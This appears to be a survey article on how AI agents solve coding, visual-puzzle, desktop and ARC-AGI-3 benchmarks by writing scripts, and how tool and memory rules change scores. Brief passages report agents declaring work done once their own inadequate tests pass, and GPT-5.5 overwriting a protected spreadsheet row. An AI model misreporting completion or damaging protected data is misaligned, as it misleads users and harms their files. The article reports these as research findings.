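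The real tasks have up to 200 lines per class, and CABRA disguises the lines that match. It renames variables, reorders lines where the order doesn't matter, splits or joins lines, rewrites 3a as a + a + a, and turns a + b into b + a. A program that compares line by line would report almost everything as different.

An agent passes only if both classes still produce the same outputs as before and neither keeps more lines than there are real differences, so it can't pass by leaving everything where it was.

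Agents' accuracy fell steeply as the classes grew from 5 to 200 lines, even though the agents had the same shell that had made the earlier tasks easy. Balepur and colleagues give the size of the drop only in a chart, but they report that Opus 4.7 still solved almost all the tasks at 50 lines, and that most models without tools solved no more than half at any length.

### Why the agents failed

The agents preserved the classes' behaviour in over 90% of cases. They usually failed by leaving too much code in the two original classes, because they had not found the exact lines that differed. They did worse as the number of differences rose from one to three to five.

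Balepur and colleagues also removed the disguises one at a time, and every agent improved most when the variables kept their names. They suggest that agents rely on names instead of working out what the code does. That would be a failure of understanding, since renaming a variable doesn't change the calculation. But matching names also make it easier for a script to compare the two texts, so this result can't show whether renaming the variables confused the models or broke their scripts.

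Agents were much more accurate when Balepur and colleagues told them that only one line differed. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the agents couldn't understand the code. The hint narrows the search, but the agent still has to recognise which lines are equivalent. Without the hint, an agent that has left six lines in each class can test that its program works, but has no easy way to learn that one line would have been enough. The score therefore seems to depend on how long an agent keeps looking for a better answer, as well as how well it understands the code.

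In a separate study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) asked agents whether implementations were correct. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Gupta also found that agents declare a job done once their own tests pass, even when the tests miss a mistake. The agents in the merging task may have stopped early for the same reason, since a solution can pass tests of behaviour and still be longer than it needs to be.

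### Could a script do the merging?

The task builds on research that uses program equivalence to test understanding. *EquiBench* (2025), for example, contains 2,400 pairs of programs, and models must judge whether the programs in each pair are equivalent. It was designed to test whether models can reason about what programs do without running them. But CABRA's agents can run the classes, which may be the new task's weak point.

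Balepur and colleagues print one pair of classes as an example. Each takes ten inputs and calculates seven intermediate values. With the numbers 1 to 10 as inputs, the values are:

| Variable in class A | Value | Variable in class B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| af | −32 | aj | −32 |
| s | 1,112 | s | 1,112 |
| v | 2,214 | al | 2,214 |
| ah | 2,206 | ai | 2,142 |
| y | −17,796 | m | −17,796 |
| q | −17,732 | z | −17,732 |
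| x | 11,038 | af | 10,718 |

Five of the seven values match, despite the new names and the rewritten lines. The first mismatch, between `ah` and `ai`, is the real difference: class B multiplies by an extra input there. The last row differs only because both lines use the result of that one. A script could confirm this by setting `ah` and `ai` to the same number and running the rest again, after which the last row would match too. (The name `af` appears in both classes for unrelated quantities, which is a trap for an agent that trusts names.)

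The longer tasks would need a more careful script. When CABRA joins two lines into one, an intermediate value disappears from one class, so its counterpart in the other class has nothing to match. The agent would also have to write the parent class in a form that leaves as little code behind as possible. But the calculations consist only of sums and products, which algebra software can expand and compare. The main evidence that the task is hard to script is therefore that six agents from mid-2026 failed to script it well.

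Newer models have done well on a related problem. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) had five models prove that pairs of programs behave the same. The 200 pairs were written in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols, and a checker backed by an automatic solver examined each step. The checker accepted between 36% and 94% of first attempts, depending on the model. When the models could revise their proofs using the checker's feedback, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both exceeded 97%. The models were told the programs' goal and did not have to find a hidden difference, so the result doesn't show that they would solve CABRA's task. It does suggest that a good checking tool would help them a great deal.

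Wang and colleagues show another way to allow tools and still measure the model's contribution. A model may leave steps of its proof for the solver to confirm, and the researchers record how much of the argument it leaves. GPT-6.1-Sol and the cheaper GPT-6-Luna both had accepted proofs on 146 tasks, so a simple pass rate would not distinguish them there. On those tasks, the steps left to the solver covered 6.6% of the program statements for GPT-6.1-Sol and 76.6% for GPT-6-Luna.

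### How long a redesign lasts

Anthropic has redesigned a hiring test several times. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes the test, a take-home exercise in which applicants make a program run faster on a simulated chip and are allowed to use AI. The first version worked from early 2024 until May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 beat almost all applicants within the four-hour limit.

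Hume started a second version from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. It lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score in two hours. During that test, the model stopped at what it took to be a hard limit, then found a way past it when Hume told it what score was possible. The agents in CABRA's merging task improved after a similar hint.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume decided against it, partly because a ban would be difficult to enforce and partly because applicants would use AI in the job. The next replacement was based on a difficult problem from Hume's own work, but Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, before any applicant saw it. Hume then turned to puzzles with a tiny, unusual set of instructions, which Opus 4.5 failed. These puzzles resembled the job much less, and Hume regretted losing the original's realism.

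The merging task has the same drawback. When programmers merge duplicated code, they can usually tell from names, comments and context what each part is for, but CABRA's classes contain random arithmetic that has no purpose. An agent that learned to match intermediate values could score well on the task and still merge two real classes badly.

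## Visual puzzles and desktop tasks solved by writing scripts

CABRA's tasks are program text, which scripts can process easily, but agents also write scripts for tasks that people do by looking at a picture or a screen. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a benchmark designed for video models. The three strongest agents beat every video model on the benchmark's leaderboard.

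A video model generates a clip from a still image and a written prompt. Researchers have begun to test these models on reasoning, because a model that can show a marker moving through a maze to the exit has in effect solved the maze. VBVR-Pro-Bench has 500 puzzles of 100 types, including mazes, sorting tasks and sequences of shapes. Each puzzle supplies the first frame and a prompt, and the model must generate a clip that shows the solution. A scoring program compares the clip with the known solution and scores it from 0 to 1.

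### A program that draws the answer

The coding agents received the same first frame and prompt, but each had to write a program that drew the clip. One puzzle asks for a red ring around the second largest of several circles. An agent can find that circle with code like this, a simplified version of one agent's program:

```python
import numpy as np
from PIL import Image
from scipy import ndimage

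frame = np.array(Image.open("first_frame.png").convert("HSV"))
groups, count = ndimage.label(frame[:, :, 1] > 80)
sizes = np.bincount(groups.ravel())[1:]
second = np.argsort(sizes)[-2] + 1
rows, cols = np.where(groups == second)
print(cols.mean(), rows.mean())
```

The code picks out the strongly coloured pixels, groups those that touch, and prints the centre of the second largest group. The rest of the program draws a ring there and saves the frames.

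The agents had to follow three rules. They could not call an image or video generation model, the kind of system they were competing with. They could change only what the prompt required, which is easy for a program because it can copy every other pixel from the first frame. The action had to unfold over the whole clip, so a program could not jump straight to the finished picture. Unlike in the earlier cases, the rules allowed code and banned the method the benchmark's designers had in mind.

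Each agent had one attempt and 30 minutes per puzzle, in a container without the solutions. The container had network access, so an agent might have been able to reach an outside video model. Luo and colleagues audited every event log and program they had kept, and report that the agents obeyed the ban.

| System | Overall score | Perception puzzles | Transformation puzzles | Tool calls per puzzle | Median seconds |
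|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.908 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Claude Code (Fable 5.1) | 0.894 | 0.934 | 0.933 | 9.2 | 105 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.893 | 0.960 | 0.884 | 25.3 | 218 |
| OpenCode (GLM-5) | 0.572 | 0.723 | 0.546 | 48.0 | 378 |
| Best video model | 0.670 | 0.488 | 0.840 | – | – |

The best video model also had an advantage, because its developers had trained it on half of the puzzle types using the benchmark's scoring program as the reward. Among general-purpose video models, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.499 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.309.

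The three leading agents had similar scores but very different token use, with Gemini CLI using about 12 times as many input tokens as Codex. Luo and colleagues took the video models' scores from the published leaderboard without running the models, so they have no usage figures to compare with the agents'. The comparison is also uneven because an agent could test and revise its program, while a video model produced a single clip.

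Some of the low scores in the table of agents are weak evidence of how well the models handle vision, because four of the 23 open-weight models never called a tool and so delivered no video.

### How the agents read the first frame

Codex mostly looked at the image and took a few pixel measurements. Claude Code looked at images 2.8 times and measured pixels 3.3 times per puzzle on average, and it checked its finished clip on 94% of puzzles. Gemini CLI opened the image file on only 10 of the 500 puzzles. It ran about 17 scripts per puzzle to print pixel values, worked out what the picture contained from those values, and used text-recognition software to read words.

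Claude Code and Codex both solved a puzzle about a sequence of circles and got the same score, but their programs worked differently. The first three circles are 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, and the solver has to choose the next one from four candidates. Claude Code's program measured the three widths, found the constant difference of 18, and looked for a candidate 75 pixels wide. Codex chose the same candidate before it wrote its program, which contained only fixed coordinates and drawing commands.

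To see how common each approach was, Luo and colleagues took the 1,385 programs that had solved the puzzle they were written for and ran each one on another puzzle of the same type. A program that measures the image can adapt to the new picture, while one with fixed coordinates draws its old answer again. On perception puzzles, 67% of the programs measured the image. On puzzles that require stored knowledge, such as how objects fall, 27% measured the image, 28% had a fixed answer, and the rest were in between.

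A model that gives a fixed answer may not have found it by looking. Gemini CLI, for example, got its fixed values from earlier scripts. A model may also write a measuring program even when it can see the answer. In the ring puzzle, Codex described the correct circle in words and then wrote a program that found it again by measurement.

Measuring may still help when judging by eye is unreliable. On puzzles about the largest angle in a triangle, agents that measured more scored higher, with Codex at 0.2, Claude Code at 0.6 and Gemini CLI at 1.0, but there were only five of these puzzles.

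Whether this counts as visual reasoning depends on what the term should cover. The agents evidently solved problems posed in pictures, which required deciding what to measure, but they did so without imagining how the scene would unfold. Many researchers who study video models are interested in that ability, and for them the scores are most useful as a warning that a system can solve these puzzles without it.

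The puzzles also suit code unusually well. Programs drew them with flat colours and exact shapes, so another program can recover the objects almost perfectly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the agents' lead on perception puzzles, and that the results may not hold for scenes with texture, shadows and partly hidden objects. They cite a benchmark in which agents rebuild real indoor videos as animated 3D scenes, where the best set-up kept only about half of the facts in the original video.

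### OSWorld and the terminal

In computer-use benchmarks, an agent has to operate a desktop much as a person would. The best known is *OSWorld*, released in 2024 with 369 tasks such as editing slides or changing a browser setting. People completed about 72% of them and the best model at the time about 12%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a harder benchmark of the same kind, reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% on *OSWorld* by September 2026.

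An OSWorld agent receives an instruction and a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux. It sees screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the buttons and menus, and acts by moving the mouse and pressing keys. When it finishes, a script checks the state of the machine. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes these agents as working "exclusively through GUI-level actions", where GUI stands for graphical user interface.

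That description is accurate about how the agent's commands reach the machine, but it doesn't rule out scripts, because an agent that can press keys can open a terminal and type a program into it.

In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI examined 361 OSWorld tasks to see how much this matters. About 15% needed only a terminal. In one of them, a user whose word processor has frozen asks the agent to close it from the command line. In a further 30%, the agent could replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python. One of these asks it to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a short script:

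```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

book = load_workbook("table.xlsx")
sheet = book.active
for row in sheet["B2:E30"]:
    for cell in row:
        if cell.value is None:
            cell.value = sheet.cell(cell.row - 1, cell.column).value
book.save("table.xlsx")
```

The agent still has to find out which file is open, but it no longer has to select a cell or use a menu. OSWorld does not penalise this, because it checks only the final state.

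Epoch AI also found that agents with a tool for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the screen. Some agents without such a tool still wrote scripts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed openpyxl, the package used above, to put contact details into a table. Epoch AI did not count how often this happened. Its percentages rest on one person's judgement of what each task requires, with a second person reviewing a sample. Even so, a rise in OSWorld scores could reflect better scripting as well as better use of the screen.

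### Scripts in a benchmark about the screen

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. It describes operating the GUI as "the central object of evaluation", yet GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and direct requests to web services. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to code and the same share to the screen. Across the two models' runs, they bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, for example by reading an application's internal data through the browser's programming functions.

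With this approach, GPT-5.5 earned about the same partial credit as Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) using a quarter of the output tokens. But it fully completed only 13.0% of tasks, compared with 18.2% for Opus. In a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet at the file-format level and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus kept the spreadsheet intact but also failed the task because it missed one manager's approval.

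These differences can't be attributed to scripting alone, since the two models also differ in ability and each had only one run per task. The harness may also have contributed, because GPT-5.5 had to write even its mouse clicks as Python code, while Opus had a dedicated tool for them.

### Web agents with and without a browser

A fairer test of the two approaches gives the same model the same tasks with different tools. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4o on WebArena, the benchmark of cloned websites. One agent used only a browser. Another used only application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send requests directly to a website's server. A third could use both.

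The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2%, and the agent that could use both methods 38.9%. In one task, the agent had to count a user's contributions to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list, used up its 15 steps and gave zero as its answer. The API agent requested the whole list and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

The API agent's success depended heavily on what each site's API offered. On the GitLab clone, which has 988 types of request, it scored 43.9%, compared with 12.8% for browsing. On the Reddit clone, it scored 9.4% with the 18 types available and 18.9% after the researchers added 13 more. They examined 100 tasks from across the benchmark and found that half were impossible through APIs alone. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) also points out that, on the web in general, APIs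 offer a much narrower range of actions than the pages people use.

The third agent could use both the API and the browser, which solved some of these problems. When it was asked to delete a product's negative reviews, it found the product through the API and handled the reviews in the browser. But it failed a task that the API agent had solved with a single request, because it tried only the browser.

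### The same models on desktop tasks in 2026

Later comparisons on desktop software came out differently. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared agents on 343 tasks that they considered suitable for either approach. The command-line agent could use Bash, Python and ready-made commands for each application. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, compared them on 440 tasks, but allowed the command-line agents to make changes only through the ready-made commands. (CLI stands for command-line interface.) The share of tasks that each model completed, with the average time per task, was:

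| Study and model | Screen only | Command line only |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% (622 s) | 67.2% (141 s) |
| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% (245 s) | 25.2% (209 s) |
| Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% (346 s) | 24.3% (249 s) |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% (456 s) | 24.3% (254 s) |

When Sonnet could script freely, it scored about six points lower but finished more than four times as fast. When it had to use the ready-made commands, it succeeded about half as often and saved little time.

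The two sets of tasks differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But Sonnet scored 24 points lower on the screen and 42 points lower on the command line in the second study, which suggests that the ban on free scripting caused some of the drop.

Zhou and colleagues imposed that ban because they wanted to compare two ways of operating an application, and an agent that rewrites the application's files with Python isn't operating it. As a result, their command-line scores depended on the quality of the commands. The commands came from *CLI-Anything* (2026), a project that gives desktop applications a command-line interface, and could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the graders checked. In a sample of 80 failures by the strongest command-line agent, the researchers blamed the commands for 93.8%.

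They then repaired the commands, and that agent, which ran GPT-5.5, improved from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best screen agent's 59.1%. But the repairs used the graders' own requirements, so the higher score is an upper limit and not what a user could expect from new software.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared command-line and screen agents on phone tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.7, using the command line without seeing the screen, completed 71.8% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark, while the best screen agent tested completed 69.3%. On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks, the scores were 51.9% and 43.2%. The screen agents ran much smaller models, so these results show that an agent can do well without the screen but not that the command line is the better interface.

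### What a screen-only rule keeps

Zhou and colleagues' rule for screen agents closes the gap in OSWorld that lets agents solve desktop tasks by writing scripts. The agent must make every change through the application's visible interface and may not open a terminal, scripting console or macro editor, even by clicking on it. It therefore has to find and operate the right controls on the screen.

Banning scripts lets a benchmark test some abilities that scripts would hide. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a booking page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. People close the pop-up easily. If an agent could delete the pop-up with a line of code, the task would no longer test timing.

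A screen-only score also better predicts how an agent will perform on software that can only be operated through its screen. Gu and colleagues worked out command-line solutions for as many phone tasks as they could, but found none for 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks and 16 of MobileWorld's 117. These tasks involved reading receipts in photographs, drawing freehand, using the camera, or finding figures that appear only inside an app, such as the total in a shopping cart.

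A graphical interface also fills in details that a script has to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues describe a task in FreeCAD, a design program, in which the agent has to add a sphere and label it "Planet". FreeCAD's menus automatically give the object the internal name "Sphere". The command-line agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, and failed the task. A user might never notice the difference, so this failure also shows that a grader can favour the method its designers expected.

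### What it gives up

The most obvious loss is efficiency. One of Zhou and colleagues' tasks requires a four-page diagram with labelled boxes. Every command-line agent created the pages and boxes directly and passed. Every screen agent failed. In the runs the researchers describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with the diagram half drawn. A low score on this task reflects how long it takes to draw boxes with a mouse, which matters little to a user who only wants the diagram.

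A benchmark built around the screen also tends to leave out requests that are hard to carry out on screen. Gu and colleagues used a language model to generate 45 such phone tasks, which people then checked. Examples include deleting every file of one type and checking whether anyone texted during yesterday's meetings. The command-line agents completed between 60.7% and 68.9% of the tasks, and the screen agents between 22.2% and 33.3%. The researchers chose the tasks to favour the command line, so the size of the gap means little, but people do make requests like these.

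Restricting agents to one method also makes a benchmark less realistic, because deployed agents rarely have to choose between scripts and the screen. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may mix screenshots, scripts and direct edits, and that their results don't show how well such a mixture would do. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that uses commands for files and repetitive operations, and the screen for anything that depends on seeing. *CLI-Anything* recommends commands as the default for many tasks, with the screen as a fallback.

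Leaderboard scores are harder to compare when some agents combine shell commands with screen actions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can do both on OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official baselines typically rely on screen actions alone. A reader comparing the scores can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shell.

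## ARC-AGI-3: one benchmark scored under different tool and memory rules

The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) avoids some of this confusion by publishing separate, labelled scores for the same model in different harnesses. On its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in one official harness and 99.9% in the other. The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. Neither let the model run code, and the scores of agents that write programs come from other tests.

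### From program search to games

The series began in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, used brute force to search for a combination of hand-written operations that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the private tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the newest benchmark, describes this approach as the dominant one for the next three years.

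This kind of search becomes much harder as the rules get longer. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used tasks that take several steps of reasoning, often applying rules in sequence. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% with a small model that kept training during the test.

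Longer rules made blind search impractical, but programs remained useful. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system in which several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The language model proposes promising programs, so the system doesn't have to try them all. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

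### Games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static tasks of earlier versions with games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and acts by pressing one of up to five keys, clicking a cell or undoing a move. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan each path so that the ghosts hold switches open. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

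Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two people had completed. For each level, it took roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it as the human baseline. An agent's score for a level is

(baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for a level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. If an agent matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fifth, and fails the sixth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or 54%.

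This formula penalizes blind search but doesn't forbid it. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition explored as many actions as they could to reach a win by chance, and they scored 12.58% and 6.71%. Official runs also stop when an agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level, but by then the agent could score at most 4% on that level.

Only moves in the game count as actions, however. The technical report explicitly leaves out tool calls and reasoning steps. If an agent may run code and has worked out the rules of a game, it can search for a solution in a simulation at no cost. A short program is enough:

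```python
from collections import deque

def plan(start, goal, step):
    queue, seen = deque([(start, [])]), {start}
    while queue:
        state, moves = queue.popleft()
        if state == goal:
            return moves
        for move in ("up", "down", "left", "right"):
            new = step(state, move)
            if new not in seen:
                seen.add(new)
                queue.append((new, moves + [move]))
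```

Here `step` is the agent's own version of the rules, which takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The program checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on until it finds the shortest route to the goal. It might examine 10,000 positions to find a route of 50 moves, but only those 50 would count as actions. Scoring by actions therefore discourages trial and error in the game but not in a simulator. The agent still has to use actions to learn the rules, which is the part of the test that a search program can't do for it.

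### Equal conditions for people and models

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* summarizes the default ban on running code as "tool use should be opt-in, not opt-out". The main reason, given in a more general passage, is to treat people and AI systems alike so that "no one is benefited by having additional information, context, strategy, or answers". ARC Prize disables web search because searches could leak the private games.

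The policy covers only the tools that ARC Prize supplies. The technical report acknowledges that a model could be using its provider's own tools behind the API, where ARC Prize can't see them. "No code" is therefore accurate for the official set-up, but ARC Prize can't confirm that every model ran without code.

Equal conditions are also hard to define for people and models. A person playing one of these games can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without any equipment, while a model has access only to what the harness sends back to it. A harness that discards the model's earlier thoughts applies the same rule to every model but puts them all at a disadvantage to people.

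### The case against purpose-built harnesses

ARC Prize objects to some harnesses even when they contain no code tool. A team that has studied the games can write what it learned into the prompts and tools, so the score partly reflects the team's intelligence. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize published a "harness" that scores 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize therefore tests models on 55 semi-private games and reserves another 55 for its competition.

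The technical report also argues that a future general intelligence wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task. At launch, ARC Prize gave models a short prompt and no tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize argues that purpose-built harnesses don't generalise, citing an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then ran them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python to search the record of its past moves. In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0.0% without it. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

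These scores support a weaker conclusion than ARC Prize's, which is that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The designers had worked with only LS20, FT09 and VC33, so TR87 was as new to them as BP35. The harness carried over very well to TR87 and not at all to BP35. That is a good reason to distrust a score from a handful of games, but it doesn't show that the harness depended on knowledge of particular games. As ARC Prize points out, the TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the board and use the controls, so its zero without the harness had some other cause.

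### OpenAI's objection about memory

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 boards.

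OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on these games, so the change closed most of the gap. The model had no new tool for running code.

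OpenAI tested its own model with its preferred settings and did not report results for competitors' models. But its explanation is convincing, because a game with hidden rules is very hard to learn if the player keeps forgetting its conclusions. ARC Prize had already moved a little in this direction. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records a change to the default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry context forward.

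Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. But he considered general API settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue".

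The Decoder's headline also mixes up such scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games used for the official leaderboard. The two models played different games under different memory rules, so the scores can't establish which was better.

### The 2026 scores under two memory rules

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness uses the same minimal interface for every provider and lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run (rounded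 to the nearest $1,000):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

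With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. More reasoning greatly improved scores in the Standard harness, where the model kept losing its earlier reasoning, but barely changed them with the Provider Adapter. The better memory also made the runs cheaper, probably because the model didn't have to work out each game repeatedly.

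The top row is puzzling because, with reasoning effort at "none", there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction may have made most of the difference, but ARC Prize did not test compaction and preserved reasoning separately. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Every run also cost more than $10,000, the limit ARC Prize's policy sets for a run on the semi-private games.

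With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games.

Later models show the same split. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary table, and presumably reflects its Provider Adapter:

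| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models' ranking changes with the harness. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two with the adapters. Gemini 4 Argon is far behind the others in the Standard harness but almost level with Fable with the adapters. The Standard harness therefore seems to measure, among other things, how well a model writes notes that it must later rely on without any other memory. Models differ in this ability, which is separate from how well they learn a game.

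### PRO-LONG, where the agent writes programs

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, using a harness by the same Duke researchers. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, which appends every board, action and result to a log file, along with the agent's summary of its plan. The agent sees the current board, can search the log with text commands or Python, and then submits up to 20 moves. The prompt is only about 30 lines and doesn't tell the agent to build a model of the game.

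Agents often built one anyway. In the game m0r0, the player moves two blocks through a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules as functions, added to them when new levels introduced switches, and ran the same kind of search as the program above over the positions of both blocks. It found routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs. In another game, Claude Fable 5 replayed its logged actions through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had inferred wrongly.

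Fox and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from code. They gave GPT-5.5 the log with increasingly powerful tools, and compared this with an ordinary coding agent that had all the tools but no log. The scores are for the 25 public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game:

| Tools | Log of past moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Yes | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | Yes | 27.2% |
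| Reading, text search and Python | Yes | 38.3% |
| All tools, including writing and editing files | Yes | 41.2% |
| All tools | No | 24.0% |

A log without any way to search it or run code helped about as much as the full set of tools without a log. Together they helped far more, because Python let the model analyse logs too long for any model to read in full. One game produced logs of more than 320,000 lines. The effects of memory and code are hard to separate on a task like this. The official harnesses avoid the problem by allowing no code and varying only the memory.

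Adding Python to reading and text search raised the score by 11.1 points, the largest step in the table. The last step, 2.9 points, is smaller than the margin of error on the final score. The results also apply to GPT-5.5, a much weaker player than Astra. Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and no code tool, so code could hardly have raised its score.

PRO-LONG is a difficult case for ARC Prize's argument against harnesses because it isn't specific to these games. Fox and colleagues also tried it on NetHack, a dungeon game where a run can last more than 10,000 actions. Over five successive games, GPT-5.6's average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 actions, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and 97.4% when the researchers kept the better of up to two runs. To average 97.4% over 25 games, it must have scored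 at least 35% on every one, including BP35, where the earlier Duke harness had scored zero with a weaker model.

These scores still come from public games, and ARC Prize refuses to treat such scores as a measure of progress. A person also gets only one first attempt at a game. NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar increase, from 30% to 100%, when it put Claude Opus 5 inside its own agent system, and credited the system's design as well as the model.

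When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote tools for each game, including programs to read the board, track the game state and plan moves. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with `maze_solver.py`. It then added `combat_solver.py` for fighting and `patrol_solver.py` for guards that move, and used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize published no score for these runs. It notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so PRO-LONG results show "the combined performance of the model and its tools". That is the right way to read them when comparing Astra with people. But nobody gave Astra a solver, and it had to discover the rules before it could write them as code. `combat_solver.py` is evidence that it had worked out how combat works, perhaps clearer evidence than a winning sequence of moves.

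### A competition open to custom systems

ARC Prize's annual competition allows purpose-built methods, which its official tests exclude. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the competition entries as running under strict limits on computing power. Frieder's entry ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access, so it could not call a leading commercial model.

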